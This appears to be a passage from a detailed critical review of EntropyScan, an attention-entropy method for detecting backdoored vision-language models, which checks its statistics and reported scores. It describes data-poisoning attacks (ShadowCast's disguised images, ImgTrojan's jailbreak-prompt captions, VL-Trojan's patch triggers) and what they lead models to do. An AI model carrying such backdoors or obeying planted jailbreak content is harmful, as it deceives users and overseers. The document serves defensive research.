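Both models process the same 200 images. EntropyScan pools each model's distances separately and compares every distance from the suspect with every distance from the reference, without matching distances that come from the same image.

The alternative is to subtract the reference's entropy from the suspect's on each image and examine the differences. In the worked example, suspect A's difference is exactly −0.05 on every image, which makes the shift unmistakable, yet the per-model AUC is 0.76 and the model passes.

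Lakens gives the formula that explains the gain. If two sets of measurements have standard deviations SD₁ and SD₂ and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their differences is

S = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2r·SD₁·SD₂)

When both standard deviations equal σ, the standard deviation of the differences is σ√(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.9, this is about 0.45σ. In an example from Lakens, two sets of scores have means of 7.7 and 8.7. The difference between the means accounts for 26% of the relevant variance if the scores come from different people and 71% if they come from the same people measured twice.

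Medical researchers rely on the same effect when they give two diagnostic tests to the same patients. In calculations by Emir and colleagues, raising the correlation between the tests from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the number of patients needed by 49% for results in discrete categories and by 68% for continuous ones.

If the fine-tuning was light, the entropies of a suspect and its reference should correlate strongly, because two models with nearly the same weights will usually spread their attention widely on the same images. Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and the suspect's entropy is lower by 0.3 standard deviations. The per-model AUC is then 0.51, barely different from an unchanged model's. In a paired comparison of 200 images, however, the average difference would be more than nine standard errors from zero.

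A paired test would be just as sensitive to harmless changes. If a clean fine-tune lowered the entropy by 0.001 on every image, the difference would be perfectly consistent, and a defender who treated consistency as evidence of a backdoor would reject the model. A paired test would therefore need its own threshold for the size of the shift, based on how far matched clean fine-tunes usually move from the reference. EntropyScan avoids this calibration by tolerating any uniform shift below roughly 1.7 standard deviations. Neither test can identify the cause of a shift, so both would flag a clean fine-tune that changed attention enough.

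## What besides a backdoor could move a model's attention away from the reference?

A high per-model AUC shows that a suspect and its reference distribute their attention differently in layer 0, but it doesn't show why. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the backdoor. They argue that training on poisoned data disturbs the weights that connect image content with words, and that this also affects images without a trigger. Their heat maps show a backdoored and a benign model spreading their layer-0 attention differently over the same clean image. Their main evidence is a comparison of layers.

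### Why the signal is strongest in layer 0

Layer 0 gave the best detection result for 80 of the 96 backdoored models. For the other 16, the best layer's AUC was only 0.005 higher than layer 0's. The signal faded quickly with depth. Ge and colleagues take this as support for their view that later layers obscure the trace.

They chose layer 0 after seeing results from the same attacks, which biases the result slightly in its favour, but 80 out of 96 is far too many to be due to chance. The explanation is less certain, because the signal could also fade for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

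The signal could seem to fade in higher layers because shifts are measured in standard deviations of the reference's entropy across images. In layer 0 the tokens carry no context yet, so the entropy may vary less between images than in higher layers. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the entropy by 0.01 in every layer. If the standard deviation is 0.005 in layer 0 and 0.02 in layer 15, the shift is 2 standard deviations in layer 0 and 0.5 in layer 15. Under the normal approximation, the AUCs are 0.86 and 0.54. Raw shifts for each layer would settle whether the signal really fades, but Ge and colleagues give only z-scores and AUCs.

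Another possible cause is that later layers attend less to the image. *From Attenuation to Attention* (2026) measured this on 500 examples and found high, broad attention to the image in layers 0 and 1, followed by a steep decline. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) also found a decline towards the middle layers, although a few heads return to the image near the output. When a head attends less to the image, more of its rescaled attention pattern may be noise.

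There is also some evidence that backdoors form elsewhere. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one part of LLaVA-1.5 at a time on poisoned data. Training the projector alone hardly produced a backdoor, but training only a few middle or final layers of the language model did, with layer 0 unchanged. They conclude that the backdoor probably sits in the middle and later layers.

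Yet Ge and colleagues detect ImgTrojan almost perfectly from layer 0. The shift there may therefore be a side effect of training on unusual data, not part of how the backdoor works. A poisoned caption doesn't match its picture, so it causes large errors at first, and training adjusts every trainable weight to reduce them. A side effect is enough for detection, but harmless oddities, such as a hundred wrong captions in a training set, might cause the same shift. Ge and colleagues did not include a clean model trained on such data, which would test this.

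### What layer-0 attention can depend on

The architecture of LLaVA-1.5 limits the possible causes. The following is a derivation from that architecture, not a result that Ge and colleagues report.

Let x be the embedding of the last token, which is the vector the model stores for that word or symbol, and let vⱼ be visual token j. Layer 0 first normalises each vector, written n(·), which removes differences in overall length. It then multiplies the result by the query matrix W_Q or the key matrix W_K, and applies a rotation R that depends on the token's position. For one head, the score of visual token j is

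sⱼ = (Rᵢ W_Q n(x)) · (Rⱼ W_K n(vⱼ)) / √d

where i is the position of the last token. The two rotations affect the score only through the distance between the tokens. The keys of the text tokens cancel when EntropyScan rescales the visual weights.

Prompts in LLaVA-1.5's usual chat format end with "ASSISTANT:", so the last token at the first generation step is a colon. The first attention row therefore shows how a colon attends to the image patches. The question affects this row only through its length, so "alignment of image and text" describes the row only loosely.

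The table follows from the formula.

| What fine-tuning changes | Entropy at the first step | Entropy at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder or projector | Can change | Can change |
| Layer 0's query or key matrix, or the normalisation before it | Can change | Can change |
| Embedding of the final colon | Can change | Changes only if the answer contains a colon or different words |
| Embeddings of other words | Stays the same | Can change |
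| The rest of layer 0 and all later layers | Stays the same | Changes only if the answer has different words |

A backdoor confined to the later layers does not change the first-step entropy of any clean image. A defender who used only that entropy would get an AUC of 0.5.

The formula also shows how easily harmless training could change the entropy. Suppose a head's scores are roughly normally distributed over N visual tokens, with standard deviation σ. The sum of the squared weights is then about exp(σ²)/N, so the effective number of tokens at q = 2 is about N·exp(−σ²). With 576 tokens and σ = 1.5, this gives 61 effective tokens and a Tsallis entropy of 0.984. If fine-tuning makes the query vectors 5% longer, whether or not the training data contained a trigger, σ rises to 1.575, the effective number of tokens falls to 48, and the entropy falls to 0.979.

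A change in answering style alone could move a model's average attention entropy away from the reference's. Suppose the entropy is 0.980 at the colon and 0.990 at every token of the answer. A reference that answers in 20 tokens averages 0.9895. A benign fine-tune that answers in two tokens averages 0.985, even though its layer 0 and its visual tokens are identical to the reference's. If the reference's average has a standard deviation of 0.0025 across pictures, the shift is 1.8 standard deviations. EntropyScan's threshold is about 1.7, so it would probably flag the model.

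Using attention from only the first step would remove this problem. Ge and colleagues do this for their heat maps, but their detection score averages over all the steps they evaluated, and they don't say how many there were.

A backdoor could affect the wording too. Guo and colleagues found that poisoned training makes a model favor the attacker's target word even when the trigger is absent, although the content of a clean picture usually overrides that preference.

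### What the attackers trained

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) kept the vision encoder frozen and trained the language model with LoRA. Tao and colleagues trained the projector and all the language model's layers, also with LoRA. Ge and colleagues used LoRA for every model but do not say which matrices it covered. If they followed the original recipes, the encoder and probably the word embeddings stayed fixed in their LLaVA-1.5 models. That leaves the projector, layer 0's query and key matrices, and the wording of the answers as possible causes.

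Their baseline detector, adapted from an image classification method called Activation Clustering, hints at which of these matter. For each image, it averages the vectors of the visual tokens at the initial layer, then checks whether the suspect model's averages and the reference's form separate clusters. It flagged most of the ImgTrojan models but almost none of the ShadowCast ones, so the visual tokens seem to have moved noticeably under ImgTrojan. Under ShadowCast, the cause is more likely to be the matrices in layer 0 or the wording, although clustering could also have missed a small change in the tokens.

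ShadowCast makes almost invisible changes to the training images only. The trained model then misreads ordinary pictures of a chosen subject, without an added trigger. In one of the four tasks that Xu and colleagues tested, the model describes junk food as healthy. COCO has many photographs of pizza, doughnuts and hot dogs, so some of the 200 "clean" images may activate this version of the backdoor. The model's answers to those images would change, which would also change the later attention rows. Part of the ShadowCast signal may therefore come from the backdoor activating rather than from a trace it leaves on clean inputs.

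The derivation does not carry over to Otter, the other model that Ge and colleagues tested. In Otter, text tokens attend to the image through separate cross-attention layers. The text sequence contains no visual tokens, so the language model's ordinary attention rows have no image entries to extract. Ge and colleagues describe only the LLaVA setup and do not explain which attention weights they used in Otter. If they used the first cross-attention layer, rescaling has no effect when the prompt contains a single image, because the weights on the image features already sum to 1.

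Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) froze the encoder and the language model in *VL-Trojan*, the attack that Ge and colleagues used on Otter. They trained only the cross-attention layers and the resampler, a module that condenses the image features. The model therefore has to store everything it learns in weights that help determine visual attention, which may be why EntropyScan scored perfectly on Otter. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about LLaVA-1.5, where a backdoor can form in layers that the statistic doesn't cover.

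It is also unclear which model was the reference for Otter. Ge and colleagues tested four vision encoders: a ResNet-50 and three sizes of vision transformer. But according to Liang and colleagues, all the released models of OpenFlamingo, on which Otter builds, use ViT-L/14, so the rule of using the developer's official release as the reference does not identify a model for the other three encoders.

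### The two benign comparisons

Ge and colleagues use the benign official release as the anchor, and EntropyScan compares every suspect model with it. They use clean fine-tunes as controls, to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model from the anchor when there is no backdoor. Each of the 96 backdoored models has a control trained with the same settings on an unpoisoned version of the data. A defender needs only the anchor, because the controls are for testing the method.

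The controls are essential because almost any fine-tuned model differs from the official release. EntropyScan flagged none of the 96 controls, so training with LoRA on these datasets for two passes through the data does not push a model past the threshold. A change in answering style is also unlikely to explain the results, since the controls learned from nearly the same answers as the backdoored models.

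But the controls cover only a small part of what people do to models before they share them:

- **Longer training.** The largest control dataset had 23,084 samples, while LLaVA-1.5's own instruction tuning used 665,000. Schedules also vary a lot. Xu and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 128, or about 27 updates. Ge and colleagues reproduced the attack on a dataset of similar size with two epochs in batches of 32, or about 215 updates.
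- **Other domains.** The LLaVA-1.5 controls learned from descriptions of general images. None of them learned to read X-rays, road scenes or scanned documents.
- **Full fine-tuning.** All the controls used LoRA, which usually changes a model less than updating every weight.
- **Merged models.** Some developers average the weights of several fine-tunes. The result may lie between its parents in layer 0, but no control tests this.
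- **Quantised models.** Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. If the rounding adds independent errors with standard deviation η to the attention scores, the effective number of tokens falls by a factor of about exp(−η²). That is 1% for η = 0.1 but 22% for η = 0.5, so mild quantisation is probably harmless and coarse quantisation may not be.

Choosing a reference is also harder when the defender doesn't know which earlier models a model was fine-tuned from. Suppose a hospital adapts LLaVA-1.5 to medical images, which shifts its entropy by 1.2 standard deviations, and a second developer fine-tunes the hospital's model and adds another 0.6 in the same direction. EntropyScan would probably flag the final model if the reference were the official release, since the total shift is 1.8. The shift from the hospital's version is only 0.6, well below the threshold, but that version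 is a safe reference only if the defender trusts the hospital.

A defender who does not know the parent can at least look for a reference from the same family. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* found that models of the same family largely share the heads that attend to images, and that this held across two sizes and two versions. The heads differed clearly between families. But a shared architecture is not enough, because someone could train a new projector from scratch for LLaVA-1.5's architecture, and its visual tokens would differ from the official model's without any backdoor.

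### How ordinary training changes visual attention

Nobody seems to have measured layer-0 visual attention entropy across many kinds of benign fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from the vision encoder. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned a version of CLIP 80 times on clean data. The runs covered satellite images (EuroSAT) and photographs of pets, full fine-tuning and LoRA, five random seeds, and four learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Xia measured the entropy of the attention that the encoder's summary token pays to the squares of the image. The table gives the range of average changes over the four learning rates.

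| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | −4.0% to +1.8% | +0.7% to +1.5% |
| Pets | −3.6% to −1.6% | −0.8% to 0.0% |

Percentages of an entropy look smaller than they are. If the entropy corresponds to 32 effective squares, a fall of 4% leaves 28.

Full fine-tuning on clean satellite images spread attention out at the lowest learning rate and concentrated it at the highest, so the same data changed the entropy in both directions. The effect also depended on the encoder version, since attention became more spread out in a second version but barely changed in the first. Ge and colleagues' controls all use the same settings as their backdoored counterparts, so they cannot show how far a clean model might drift under settings chosen by someone else.

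LoRA moved the average entropy less than full fine-tuning in most cases. This helps EntropyScan because many shared models use LoRA. The largest changes were in the encoder's last layers. When models were fine-tuned on pets at the highest learning rate, the last layer's entropy fell by 20% under full fine-tuning and by 12% under LoRA. People who fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 often freeze the encoder, and then none of this drift reaches the language model.

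Three studies of the language model measured how much attention the image gets after other kinds of benign training, and they disagree about the early layers:

- *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports a rise in layers 0 to 7 after post-training, by as much as 10.2% in layer 6. The description of the measurement is inconsistent, however, giving the sample as both 1,000 images and 50.
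- *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, increased attention to the image in the middle and late layers and left the early layers largely unchanged.
- *P²-DPO* (2026) trained a model to prefer better-grounded answers and found that attention to the image moved from the early layers to the middle and late ones. In layer 30, the image's share rose from 10.6% to 12.8%.

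EntropyScan divides out the image's total share of attention, so these changes would not necessarily affect its score. But they show that harmless training can substantially alter visual attention. The first and third suggest that this can include the early layers, though none of the three points to layer 0 specifically.

Two studies looked at how attention is distributed within the image. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared middle-layer attention in OpenVLA, a vision-language model fine-tuned to control robots, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general model. OpenVLA's attention was diffuse and only weakly related to the object named in the instruction, while Qwen2.5-VL attended to the right object. OpenVLA does not descend from Qwen2.5-VL, so this comparison can't show what fine-tuning changed. But adding a training objective gave OpenVLA sharp, object-centred maps, so the method of training clearly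 matters. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) compared attention maps before and after benign LoRA tuning and found that the change depended on the model family. In Phi models, for instance, tuning mainly removed noise. Both studies judged the maps by eye, so neither gives a number to compare with EntropyScan's threshold.

### Changing the test images

The test images are a less likely source of false alarms, because the suspect and the reference see the same ones. Replacing COCO 2017 with either of two other photo collections barely changed the average AUC and raised F1 from 0.938 to 0.969. The AUC with COCO 2017 in this test is 0.879, compared with an overall average of 0.966, so the test evidently covered only some of the models, probably those with ShadowCast. This makes the test more informative, because near-perfect scores would have hidden any effect of the images.

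As with ShadowCast, the number of images made little difference for the other two attacks. With 100 to 1,000 images, the average AUC was between 0.992 and 0.995 for ImgTrojan and always 1.000 for VL-Trojan.

A model adapted to chest X-rays might still cause a false alarm, because it might describe a street photograph in the language of a radiology report. Its answers would then differ from the reference's on every image, so testing more photographs would not prevent the false alarm.

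### Backdoored text models

EntropyScan depends on a trace that is present even when the trigger is absent, but earlier work on text models found a strong trace with the trigger and little or none without it.

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied versions of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether a review is positive or negative. BERT is a language model that reads a whole text at once. They looked for heads in which most words attend mainly to the same token. On clean reviews, such heads were common in both backdoored and normal models. When the researchers inserted the trigger, the attention in many of these heads in the backdoored models moved to the trigger, and the entropy of the attention fell.

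This drift was a good sign of a backdoor. At least one head that normally focuses on punctuation and other separators drifted in 80% to 93% of the backdoored models, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 1% of the clean models. The drifting heads were mostly in the last few layers.

Lyu later found that average entropy on clean text is about the same in clean and backdoored models. That comparison used 80 random text samples, and Lyu calls average entropy an unreliable index for finding backdoors. This part of Lyu's thesis reprints experiments from *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023).

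The thesis also reports that words in clean text receive nearly the same average attention in both kinds of model, 0.039 and 0.040. The weights in each row sum to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of tokens in any model, and the match is not evidence that the models are similar. The figures for triggers are informative because they measure attention to particular tokens. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, the trigger received 89% of the attention in backdoored models and 21% in clean ones.

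Lyu's group also built a detector, AttenTD, based on the drift. It inserts a fixed list of neutral words into a text and checks whether any of them captures the attention, so it works only if the list contains the trigger or something like it. When half of the models were clean and the attacker had deliberately strengthened attention to the trigger in the other half, its accuracy was 50% for seven of ten attacks, no better than guessing, and 67% for the other three.

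These results don't refute Ge and colleagues, because Lyu's average over the whole network could dilute a local change. Standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If a backdoor lowered the entropy by 0.5 in every head of the first layer and nowhere else, the average would fall by only 0.04, which random differences between text samples could hide. EntropyScan instead measures one layer and uses the same images for both models.

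Triggers in text and images also enter a model differently. A rare word has its own embedding, which the model uses only when the word appears. EP, one of the attacks that Lyu tested, changes only the trigger word's embedding, so attention on clean text stays exactly the same. An image patch passes through the same projector and key matrix as every other part of every image, so learning to recognise a trigger there may also change how the model processes clean images. This is at most a partial explanation of why image backdoors leave a trace that text backdoors don't, since several of Lyu's attacks retrained the whole network and still left the average entropy about the same.

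If the explanation is right, EntropyScan should do worse on vision-language models with text triggers. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes 16 suitable test models, which researchers backdoored by fine-tuning them with LoRA on poisoned text alone. Training without images gives the projector no training signal, so the visual tokens should stay the same. EntropyScan could then detect the backdoor only if fine-tuning changed layer 0's query and key matrices or the words of the answer. Ge and colleagues did not test such models, and their account of disturbed alignment does not predict whether the entropy would change.

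## How is detection scored, and what do the reported scores show?

Ge and colleagues tested EntropyScan on 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones. Judging from the recall they report, it flagged 93 of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. That is a strong result for a method that needs no trigger. However, the contents of two columns in their results don't match the headings, and 96 clean models are too few to show that a flag would usually be right in practice.

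### Scoring a test of whole models

Precision, recall and F1 are calculated for whole models as they are for training samples, but by counting models instead of samples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of backdoored models that the detector flags and the share of clean models that it does not flag. The table gives all four scores for three detectors, each tested on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models.

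| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 93 backdoored models and no clean ones | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Flags every model | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Flags no model | undefined | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

F1 and balanced accuracy are nearly equal for a good detector but differ for a useless one. For example, a detector that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

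All four measures depend on the cut-off, but the across-model AUC doesn't, because it is the chance that a random backdoored model ranks above a random clean one. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports it together with cross-entropy, following the convention of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln of the probability given to the right answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, while one that gives the wrong answer a probability of 99% scores 4.6 for that model. EntropyScan has no cross-entropy because it doesn't give a probability.

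EntropyScan computes a separate AUC for each suspect model. Averaging these AUCs over backdoored models does not give an across-model AUC, which also depends on the scores of clean models. Suppose three backdoored models have per-model AUCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, and three clean models have 0.78, 0.60 and 0.55. The average for the backdoored models is 0.85. The across-model AUC is 0.89, because the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. If the clean models had 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94 instead, the average would still be 0.85, but the across-model AUC would be 0.11.

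### What activates each backdoor

The 96 backdoored models come from three attacks. Ge and colleagues used ShadowCast and ImgTrojan on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and VL-Trojan on Otter-3B.

| Attack | What the attacker changes in training | What activates the backdoor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, Label Attack | Pictures of one subject, so that the encoder takes them for another | An ordinary picture of the second subject | The name of the first subject |
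| ShadowCast, Persuasion Attack | The same, with a longer description as the text | An ordinary picture, for example of junk food | A misleading account, for example that the food is healthy |
| ImgTrojan | The captions of a few images | One of those same images | Answers to harmful requests |
| VL-Trojan | Images, questions and answers | An image patch, a text trigger or both | "Banana" |

ShadowCast alters only training images, although Ge and colleagues describe its triggers as invisible changes to the whole image. In one task, Xu and colleagues start from photographs of Joe Biden and change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, until the encoder's output resembles its output for a photograph of Donald Trump. They pair the result with a text that mentions Biden, so the picture and text match to a human reviewer. The model learns to connect Trump's visual features with Biden's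 name and later misidentifies unaltered photographs of Trump when asked "Who is this person?" With 50 poisoned samples, about 1.4% of the data, the attack worked more than 95% of the time.

ShadowCast has no trigger pattern for a defender to find, so it is a useful test for a method that claims not to need one. It is also awkward to score, because a model can behave as the attacker wants without being poisoned. In another of the four tasks, the attacker wants the model to say that playing video games is good for children's physical health. Xu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 already said so for about half of the test images after training on clean data alone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem from the TrojAI programme. Models often learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, which the programme calls natural trojans,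 and these make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. A "clean" model in such a test is one that nobody poisoned, but it may still have hidden triggers.

ImgTrojan replaces an image's caption with a jailbreak prompt, which is text designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. The attacker later shows the model the same image and asks for a description. The model replies with the jailbreak prompt, and the attacker then makes the harmful request. Using a prompt called AntiGPT and 92 poisoned images, Tao and colleagues got harmful answers 83.5% of the time with this two-round method, but only 20.3% of the time when they made the request without first asking for a description.

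The other prompt, "hypothetical response", was much less effective. Its success rate was 28.1% with 92 poisoned images and between 0% and 8.3% with nine or fewer, while a model trained on clean data gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time. Ge and colleagues publish success rates only for ShadowCast. If their models that used the "hypothetical response" prompt behaved like the originals, some of them had no working backdoor.

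VL-Trojan optimises its patch so that the vision encoder's output for patched images is far from its output for clean ones, so the attacker needs the victim's encoder or a substitute. Liang and colleagues designed patches with the same four encoders that Ge and colleagues list for Otter, but always attacked a model with ViT-L/14. Ge and colleagues may therefore have attacked one version of Otter with patches designed on four encoders, instead of building four versions. If so, the test set covers two architectures with one type of encoder, and the official release would be a suitable reference for all the Otter models.

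### Results by attack

The table compares EntropyScan with the Activation Clustering baseline. Both methods have a reported precision of 1.000 in every row. The shift is the number of standard deviations that would produce the given per-model AUC if entropies were normally distributed with equal spread. EntropyScan's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a shift of 1.7.

| Attack | Recall | Average AUC | Equivalent shift | Recall, Activation Clustering |
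|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, Label Attack | 0.875 | 0.852 | 2.0 | 0.094 |
| ShadowCast, Persuasion Attack | 0.938 | 0.926 | 2.5 | 0.000 |
| ImgTrojan, hypothetical | 1.000 | 0.987 | 3.5 | 0.938 |
| ImgTrojan, AntiGPT | 1.000 | 0.998 | 4.4 | 0.844 |
| VL-Trojan, each of four encoders | 1.000 | 1.000 | too large to estimate | 1.000 |

Ge and colleagues trained ShadowCast models on four tasks at eight poisoning rates, for a total of 32 models, 16 for each variant. The recalls then correspond to 14 and 15 detections out of 16, so all three missed models were ShadowCast models. The average for the Label Attack is close to the threshold, and a somewhat stricter threshold would miss more of these models.

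The perfect recall on the other two attacks is harder to understand. Ge and colleagues say that poisoning rates in the benchmark start at 0.01%. The lowest rate for ShadowCast is 0.14%, so the 0.01% must belong to ImgTrojan or VL-Trojan. At that rate, about one of ImgTrojan's 9,198 samples would be altered, or two of VL-Trojan's 23,084. ImgTrojan's altered sample would have influenced two of about 575 training updates. EntropyScan nevertheless flagged that model and classified its matched fine-tune as clean, though the two supposedly differed only in that sample.

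A mislabelled percentage may explain this. Tao and colleagues list 92 images out of 9,198 as a poisoning rate of "0.01%" when it is 1%, and Ge and colleagues may have adopted the label. If Ge and colleagues' figure is right, though, poisoning seems an unlikely cause of such a large difference in attention. Other differences between the backdoored and clean models, such as how the two groups were prepared, would then be worth ruling out. Publishing each model's AUC next to its number of poisoned samples would show whether this is a real problem.

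### The column headed F1

Every value in the F1 column equals (1 + recall) / 2, which is not the formula for F1. For a recall of 0.875, the column lists 0.938, while the actual F1 is 0.933. For Activation Clustering on the Persuasion Attack, it lists 0.500 with a recall of 0, but F1 is always 0 when recall is 0.

The values match both balanced accuracy and the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, which are equal here because no clean model was flagged. Someone could easily compute the arithmetic mean by mistake instead of the harmonic mean, so it is impossible to tell from the values alone which measure was used.

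| | Reported "F1" | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EntropyScan, Label Attack | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| EntropyScan, Persuasion Attack | 0.969 | 0.968 |
| Activation Clustering, Label Attack | 0.547 | 0.171 |
| Activation Clustering, Persuasion Attack | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Activation Clustering, average of all eight rows | 0.867 | 0.757 |

The error barely affects EntropyScan and flatters the baseline, so correcting it widens EntropyScan's lead.

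Ge and colleagues also make smaller errors in their averages. They report EntropyScan's average recall on ShadowCast as 0.9535, which is actually the average of the "F1" column. The average recall is 0.906. Their overall recall of 0.973 and overall AUC of 0.966 are averages of only seven of the eight rows, leaving out one VL-Trojan encoder. Averaging all eight rows gives 0.977 and 0.970, and pooling the 96 models gives a recall of 93/96, or 0.969. Activation Clustering's averages include all eight rows. The omitted encoder may have been a late addition.

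The recall of 0.094 for Label Attack doesn't fit a group of 16 models, because it would mean one and a half detections. The smallest group that could produce it has 32 models, of which the detector flags three. If all four LLaVA rows had 32 models, there would be 128 backdoored models before counting any Otter ones. This makes the exact counts uncertain but doesn't change the overall pattern of results.

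### The column headed AUC

Ge and colleagues say their AUC measures how well the method distinguishes backdoored models from benign ones. That would make it an across-model AUC, but it cannot be one given the recall figures they report.

For the Label Attack, EntropyScan flagged 87.5% of the backdoored models and no clean ones, so every flagged model scored above every clean model. The across-model AUC must therefore be at least 0.875, even if all the other backdoored models scored below every clean one, but the reported value is 0.852. For ImgTrojan, the threshold separates the backdoored and clean models perfectly, so the across-model AUC must be 1, but the reported values are 0.987 and 0.998.

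The reported AUCs must therefore be averages of the backdoored models' individual AUCs. The comparison of layers fits this, because Ge and colleagues name the best layer for each of the 96 models, which they could do only if each model had its own AUC.

The reported AUCs understate how well the method ranks models. By the same argument, the across-model AUC is at least 0.875 for the Label Attack, at least 0.938 for the Persuasion Attack, exactly 1 for the other two attacks, and at least 0.969 overall.

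All 96 clean models had AUCs below the 0.8 threshold, but their individual AUCs are not reported, so it is unclear how far below they were. If they were around 0.55, a defender could lower the threshold to catch the three missed models. If many were around 0.78, slightly longer fine-tuning on clean data could push some of them above the threshold.

### The baselines

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the baseline, which was designed to find poisoned samples in a classifier's training data. The method trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every sample. For each class, it reduces the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means. A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign may get the same label, but the network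 uses different features to assign it, so the two end up in different clusters. In an unpoisoned class, the clusters tend to be about equal in size, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.

Ge and colleagues had to change most of this to judge a model without its training data. Their version clusters the averaged visual tokens of the suspect and the reference, and uses the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters match the two models. The index is 1 when they match exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. With 200 images per model, two clusters that each contain 90% of one model's images and 10% of the other's have an index of 0.64. The detector flags the suspect if the index exceeds a threshold, but Ge and colleagues don't give its value.

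This version can miss a consistent change. K-means splits the data along its largest division, which may be between indoor and outdoor scenes. If fine-tuning moves every vector by the same small amount, the clusters will still separate indoor from outdoor scenes, each cluster will contain half of each model's images, and the index will be about 0. The original method also worked best with the last hidden layer, while the adaptation uses the first. The adaptation's near-total failure on ShadowCast is therefore weak evidence against the method that Chen and colleagues proposed.

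Even such a crude comparison detected every VL-Trojan model. Half of the rows in the results come from this attack, which both methods detect perfectly, so those rows raise both averages without helping to compare the methods. On the four LLaVA rows alone, EntropyScan's average recall is 0.953 and Activation Clustering's is 0.469.

Ge and colleagues also describe adaptations of two other methods, but report no scores for either. One is BYE, the method for cleaning training sets. The adapted version averages each model's entropies over clean images, fits two Gaussians to the averages of all the models under test, and classifies the group with lower entropy as backdoored. It needs a pool of models to compare, so a defender with one downloaded model could not use it. It also still assumes that backdoors lower entropy, which was not true for some triggers even when the trigger was in the image.

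The second is Semantic Reward Defense (SRD), which was originally designed to disrupt backdoors while a model is in use. The adapted version compares the words in the suspect's answers with those in the reference's. For each image, it averages two similarity measures: the share of distinct words the answers have in common and the cosine similarity of their word counts. Suppose the reference writes "a brown dog is running on the beach" and the suspect writes "dog running on beach". The first measure is 0.50 and the second is 0.71, so the suspicion score is one minus their average, or 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, although both answers are correct. A clean fine-tune that taught the model to answer briefly would therefore look suspicious. Scores for SRD would have been valuable for showing how much of the difference between backdoored and clean models is visible in the text alone.

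### How often would a flag be right?

EntropyScan's precision of 1.000 comes from a test in which half of the models were backdoored. Precision depends on the share of backdoored models, which is presumably much lower among the models that people download.

It also depends on the false alarm rate, which the test does not determine precisely. If a detector flags a share f of all clean models, the chance that it flags none of 96 independent ones is (1 − f)⁹⁶. This falls to 5% at f = 3.1%, so a true rate of up to about 3% is compatible with seeing no false alarms, at the 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of clean models gives approximately the same upper limit.

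Suppose 1 model in 100 is backdoored and a defender tests 10,000. EntropyScan would flag about 97 of the 100 backdoored models and, at a false alarm rate of 3.1%, about 304 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 24% of its flags would be correct. The table gives the share of correct flags for other cases, with a recall of 0.969 throughout.

| Share of models that are backdoored | False alarm rate 3.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
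|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 9% | 49% |

The 3.1% is an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, so the true rate for models like the controls could be far lower. But showing this would take many more clean models. If 1 in 100 models is backdoored, a defender who wants at least half of the flags to be right would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. For at least nine in ten flags to be right, the defender would need about 2,800.

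The calculation also assumes that the 96 clean models are independent. They are not, because each is the counterpart of a backdoored model, and some of those backdoored models are very similar. For ShadowCast, eight of the backdoored models for a given task differ only in their poisoning rate. Without the poison, their clean counterparts must have nearly the same training data, so they are nearly copies of one another. If the 96 clean models provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, the upper bound on the false positive rate rises from 3% to 22%. If 1 in 100 models is backdoored, as few as 4% of the flagged models might then actually have a backdoor.

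The two bounds also don't cover kinds of fine-tune absent from the controls, such as a model adapted to X-rays, and adding more near-copies would not change that. Testing a few dozen clean models from different developers would probably be more informative about false alarms than hundreds of new runs on the same datasets.

A pass is more informative than a flag, at least for attacks like the three tested. If 1 model in 100 is backdoored, about 3 in 10,000 of the models that pass would contain a backdoor. A flag is best treated as a reason to investigate further, since even at the pessimistic false-positive rate of 3.1%, it raises the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 24%.

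### Which entropy works best?

Ge and colleagues repeated the test with two other entropies. The column headed F1 probably has the same error as before.

| Entropy | "F1" | Average per-model AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| Rényi | 0.938 | 0.932 |
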